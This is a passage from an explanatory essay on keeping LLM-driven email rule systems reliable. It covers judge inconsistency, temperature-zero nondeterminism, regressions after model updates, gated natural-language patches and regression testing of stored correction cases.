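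The firm can keep part of the premise by using code to check whatever conditions it can test. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether a disclosure met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement.

LLMs are unreliable at making this division. Rhodes had four of them sort 832 conditions into those that a fixed procedure can settle and those that need judgement. Agreement between pairs of models was 0.92 to 0.99 on obvious examples but 0.20 to 0.50 on conditions from the EU AI Act and US financial guidance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o wrongly assigned 1% of the judgement conditions in those legal texts to code, but 71% of those in a working agent's rules. The 71% figure covers only 24 conditions, and an LLM supplied most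 of the reference answers. Still, all four models made this error more often on the agent's rules, perhaps because names such as `customer_consent_logged` look mechanical.

Rhodes's remedy is to write the code and test that its result changes when someone changes the facts it depends on, and stays the same when someone only rewords the record. A check for upset customers that searches for "disappointed" would fail if a customer wrote "let down" instead.

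### Conditions that a model judges

An LLM's answers can vary even when a developer sets its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, but providers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests slightly alters the calculation. *GYROval* (2026) describes a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. Special software made all 1,000 identical, but settings of this kind slow a model by roughly a third, and the hosted services don't guarantee identical output. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero.

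How much this matters depends on the model and the case. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) had four LLM judges choose the better of two answers, ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9% overall, but about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, so roughly one comparison in eight accounted for all its changes.

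An LLM's answers are most likely to vary on close calls. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the underlying probabilities and found that the variation hardly affects those near 0 or 1 but matters between 0.2 and 0.8. An LLM will probably call Omar upset every time, but it may well give different answers about a customer who writes "This is the second time I've asked about the invoice."

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) tested how consistently models give a yes-or-no label for whether a summary contradicts its source, a task closer to deciding whether a condition holds than choosing between two answers is. Three open models labelled the same summaries three times each, and their agreement with themselves ranged from 0.33 to 0.79 on a similar chance-corrected scale. Turning off the randomness gave slightly less accurate labels than a majority vote over three runs.

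Majority voting over repeated runs helps, but it can take many runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Omran and colleagues set Agent Gym to report a suspected policy violation only if three runs agree, which reduces false alarms but makes real violations easier to miss.

For the tree, a wavering judgement undermines the check against a cornerstone case. Suppose somebody adds an exception to rule 1, and the LLM finds its condition false of Marta's email nine times in ten. A single check will probably pass. One in ten later emails just like Marta's will then get the wrong instruction. Errors also build up along a path. If an email passes four conditions and the LLM gives its usual answer to each 97% of the time, independently, the email follows its usual path in

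0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

of runs. Saving the answers for reuse, as Handschuh and colleagues' framework does, would make later checks repeatable, but the LLM would still judge every new email afresh.

A judge can also give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 for repeating their own verdicts but also had a marked bias related to the order of the two answers. Such a judge could satisfy the guarantee as "TSH below 13" did, by protecting the stored cases while misleading the firm about new ones.

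### Reasons that a model guesses

If Omar's correction arrives as an edit with no reason attached, an LLM has to write rule 2's condition. Both "the reader is upset" and "the email reports damaged goods" are true of his email and false of Marta's. But a customer furious about an invoice would get an apology only under the first condition.

Another model's agreement with the guess is weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors that a specialised judging model made when applying written criteria. Three LLMs repeated those errors in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Rhodes first tried accepting a code check if its results agreed with a reference LLM's. Agreement rose from 30% to 77% across groups of conditions, but the share of conditions that code could settle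 did not rise with it.

This premise is the easiest to restore because a person can write the condition. Someone writing in English even has an advantage over the pathologist, who could choose only from recorded features. An employee can write "the reader is upset" without waiting for anyone to add a field.

### Changes beneath every rule

The LLM interprets every condition and instruction in the email tree, so replacing the model can change how all of them work even if nobody edits a rule. Anthropic warned users of its Claude 4 models that they might have to ask explicitly for the "above and beyond" behaviour they had liked in earlier versions. *The Ultimate Guide to Claude Opus 4.7* (Huryn, 2026) quotes the company's advice that this model "will not silently generalize". An older model told to apologise to Omar might also have dropped the cheerful sign-off, while a more literal one might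 apologise but keep it.

Better average performance doesn't prevent this. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked older and newer versions of two small models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each.

| Update | Change in average accuracy | Questions with a reliable gain | Questions with a reliable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +1.6 points | 11.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.8 points | 15.3% | 12.7% |

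Chance could explain the number of losses in the Qwen pair, but not in the Llama pair. Larger models may be more stable. For a store of corrections, the losses matter more than the average, because if the old model already handles every stored case correctly, an update cannot improve the results on those cases but can make them worse.

It is hard to know in advance which cases an update will damage. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict which cases a new version would get wrong after the old version had got them right, using the model's confidence and several measures of how far its behaviour had shifted. No measure worked best across all tasks and updates.

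The firm could stay on the old version, but often only for a while. Ayyagari had to abandon a planned comparison because the cloud platform withdrew an older Gemini model during the study. A firm that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep using that version indefinitely.

### Drafts with no single right answer

Thyroid comments came from a list, so a program could check a stored case by comparing the old comment with the new one. But two good replies to Omar might not share a sentence, so nearly every rerun would fail if the text had to be identical. Each stored case therefore needs a test for whether a new reply is acceptable.

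LLM judges agree with reference labels much more closely when there is a right answer. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.88 with the labels on a benchmark of objectively correct and incorrect answers, but only 0.49 with people's preferences between chatbot replies. People also disagree with each other when there is no right answer. Haldar and Hockenmaier cite a set of summary ratings in which agreement among experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second.

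It helps to test for particular faults instead of overall quality. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends checking whether an output breaks a stated constraint, for example by introducing a factual error. For Omar, the firm might require the draft to greet him, apologise before anything else and promise no refund the firm hasn't approved. Code can test the first requirement. A person or an LLM has to judge the other two, but those are much narrower questions than whether the email is good.

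### Patches with a separate gate

One way to make a sentence behave more like a ripple-down exception predates ChatGPT. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, corrected a language model with sentences such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". They trained one part of the network, the gate, to estimate the probability g that the condition holds. Another part works out the answer assuming that it does. The system combines them as

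final answer = g × (answer with the patch) + (1 − g) × (original answer)

where each "answer" is a set of probabilities. When g is close to zero, the original answer stands almost unchanged. The researchers compared this with simply putting the patch in the model's prompt.

| Restaurant reviews | Patch in the prompt | Patch with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reviews where the patch applies: correct answers | 68.7% | 100% |
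| Invented reviews where it doesn't: answers unchanged | 63.8% | 100% |
| Real reviews where the patch applies: correct answers | 55.7% | 79.6% |
| Real reviews where it doesn't: answers unchanged | 97.6% | 99.4% |

The real reviews in the table are the hard ones, which praised the food and criticised the service or the reverse. Today's models follow a sentence in a prompt far better than this model did, but they still apply instructions too widely, as Lu and colleagues found with the coffee drinker's preference. It is therefore still useful to decide separately whether a rule applies. That decision also produces a value an inspector can log, g, which shows how strongly the system applied the patch to a given case.

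The gate often let a patch through when it didn't apply. In a test of finding married couples in text, six of seven patches made the model worse when used alone, yet all seven together raised F1 from 65.5 to 72.9. With all seven available, the system used only the patch with the highest g, which was often a better choice. Deleting one patch could therefore make the system use another where it didn't apply, much as editing one rule in GARVAN-ES1 could disrupt others. When the patches turned a wrong answer into a right one, the chosen patch applied only 72% of the time. In the other cases, an inspector reading a log of the patch would have found the wrong reason for a right answer.

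### A stored case as a repeated test

Software teams rerun regression tests after every change to check that old faults haven't returned. The risk-based framework proposes a fixed set of these tests for LLM systems, including previously observed failures. The team would rerun the set whenever the model, the prompt template or a large part of the reference documents changes.

Omar's case could work like this:

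1. The firm stores his email, the correction, rule 2 and the three requirements for an acceptable draft.
2. It generates 20 drafts with the current model. Nineteen meet all three requirements, a pass rate of 95%.
3. The provider releases a new model. The firm generates 20 more drafts, and 14 pass, which is 70%.

If the new model's true pass rate is 70%, a single rerun would have missed the problem seven times in ten. Twenty runs are still too few to settle whether the update made a difference, because if it had made none, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up about 9% of the time. The same rates over 100 drafts from each model would leave little doubt. Even 20 passes out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 86%.

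A single run can miss real changes and flag false ones. In Cacioli's Llama comparison, single runs missed 42% of the questions whose accuracy had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were false alarms. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its systems, but ordinary variation could explain the failure just as well.

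Reading the failed drafts can help the firm find which part of the rule to fix. If the LLM decided that Omar wasn't upset, the fault is in the condition, which the firm might reword. If the LLM recognised that he was upset but still opened with the delivery schedule, the instruction needs revising. The firm can tell these cases apart only if it logs the LLM's judgement separately from the draft.

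The guarantee for stored cases then becomes

p′(s) ≥ t for every stored case s

where p′(s) is the pass rate after the change and t is a level the firm has chosen, such as 90%. The firm can only estimate p′(s), so it never knows for certain that the condition holds. It also has to repeat the tests after each change. When somebody adds a rule, the tree limits the work to stored emails that at least sometimes reach that rule, because the drafting prompt contains only one rule's instruction. If all the rules shared a prompt, as in an instruction file, any new sentence could affect any case. A new model requires a full rerun in both designs.

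With 500 stored cases and 20 drafts each, a full rerun takes 10,000 drafts. Testing each case at the usual 5% significance level could also raise up to about 25 false alarms even if nothing had changed. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting related cases into groups, running a few from each and concentrating on the groups that seem most affected. On software-repair tasks, this found damaged groups sooner than testing them in random order. But a group's average can hold steady while one correction in it stops working, and the cases were stored to protect individual corrections. A case where failure could hurt somebody, such as Eve's thyroid report, should keep its own test and threshold.

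### Consolidating corrections by counting

As corrections pile up, people will want a shorter version, but an LLM that repeatedly rewrites its notes tends to lose the conditions under which each correction applies. Qin and colleagues' robot memory avoids this by using ordinary code to group past attempts by skill, object and surroundings, count the successes and failures in each group, and write one row per group. In a test with 1,000 recorded attempts, neither shuffling their order nor processing them a second time changed the stored result.

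The firm could do the same with its email edits. Code could group the edits by type of recipient and by whether the email was a reply. It could then record that the user removed the greeting from nine of ten replies to suppliers, and link to all ten so that anyone could check the count.

But code can count only what someone has recorded as a field. Qin and colleagues' program skips events that lack the right fields and does not try to generalise from free text. "The reader is upset" would not get a row unless a person or a model had already labelled the emails, which reintroduces the problem of inconsistent judgement.

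Qin and colleagues would require four safeguards before allowing an LLM to write such entries. The software would sign each entry with the model, prompt version and settings that produced it. A person would approve each entry before it was used. Each entry's type would have to come from a fixed list. The counted rows would stay in place, and the software would flag any LLM entry that contradicted them. For example, if the LLM wrote "never greet suppliers" but the counts showed that the user kept the greeting in first emails to suppliers, a reviewer would see the conflict before the next supplier received a first email without a greeting.
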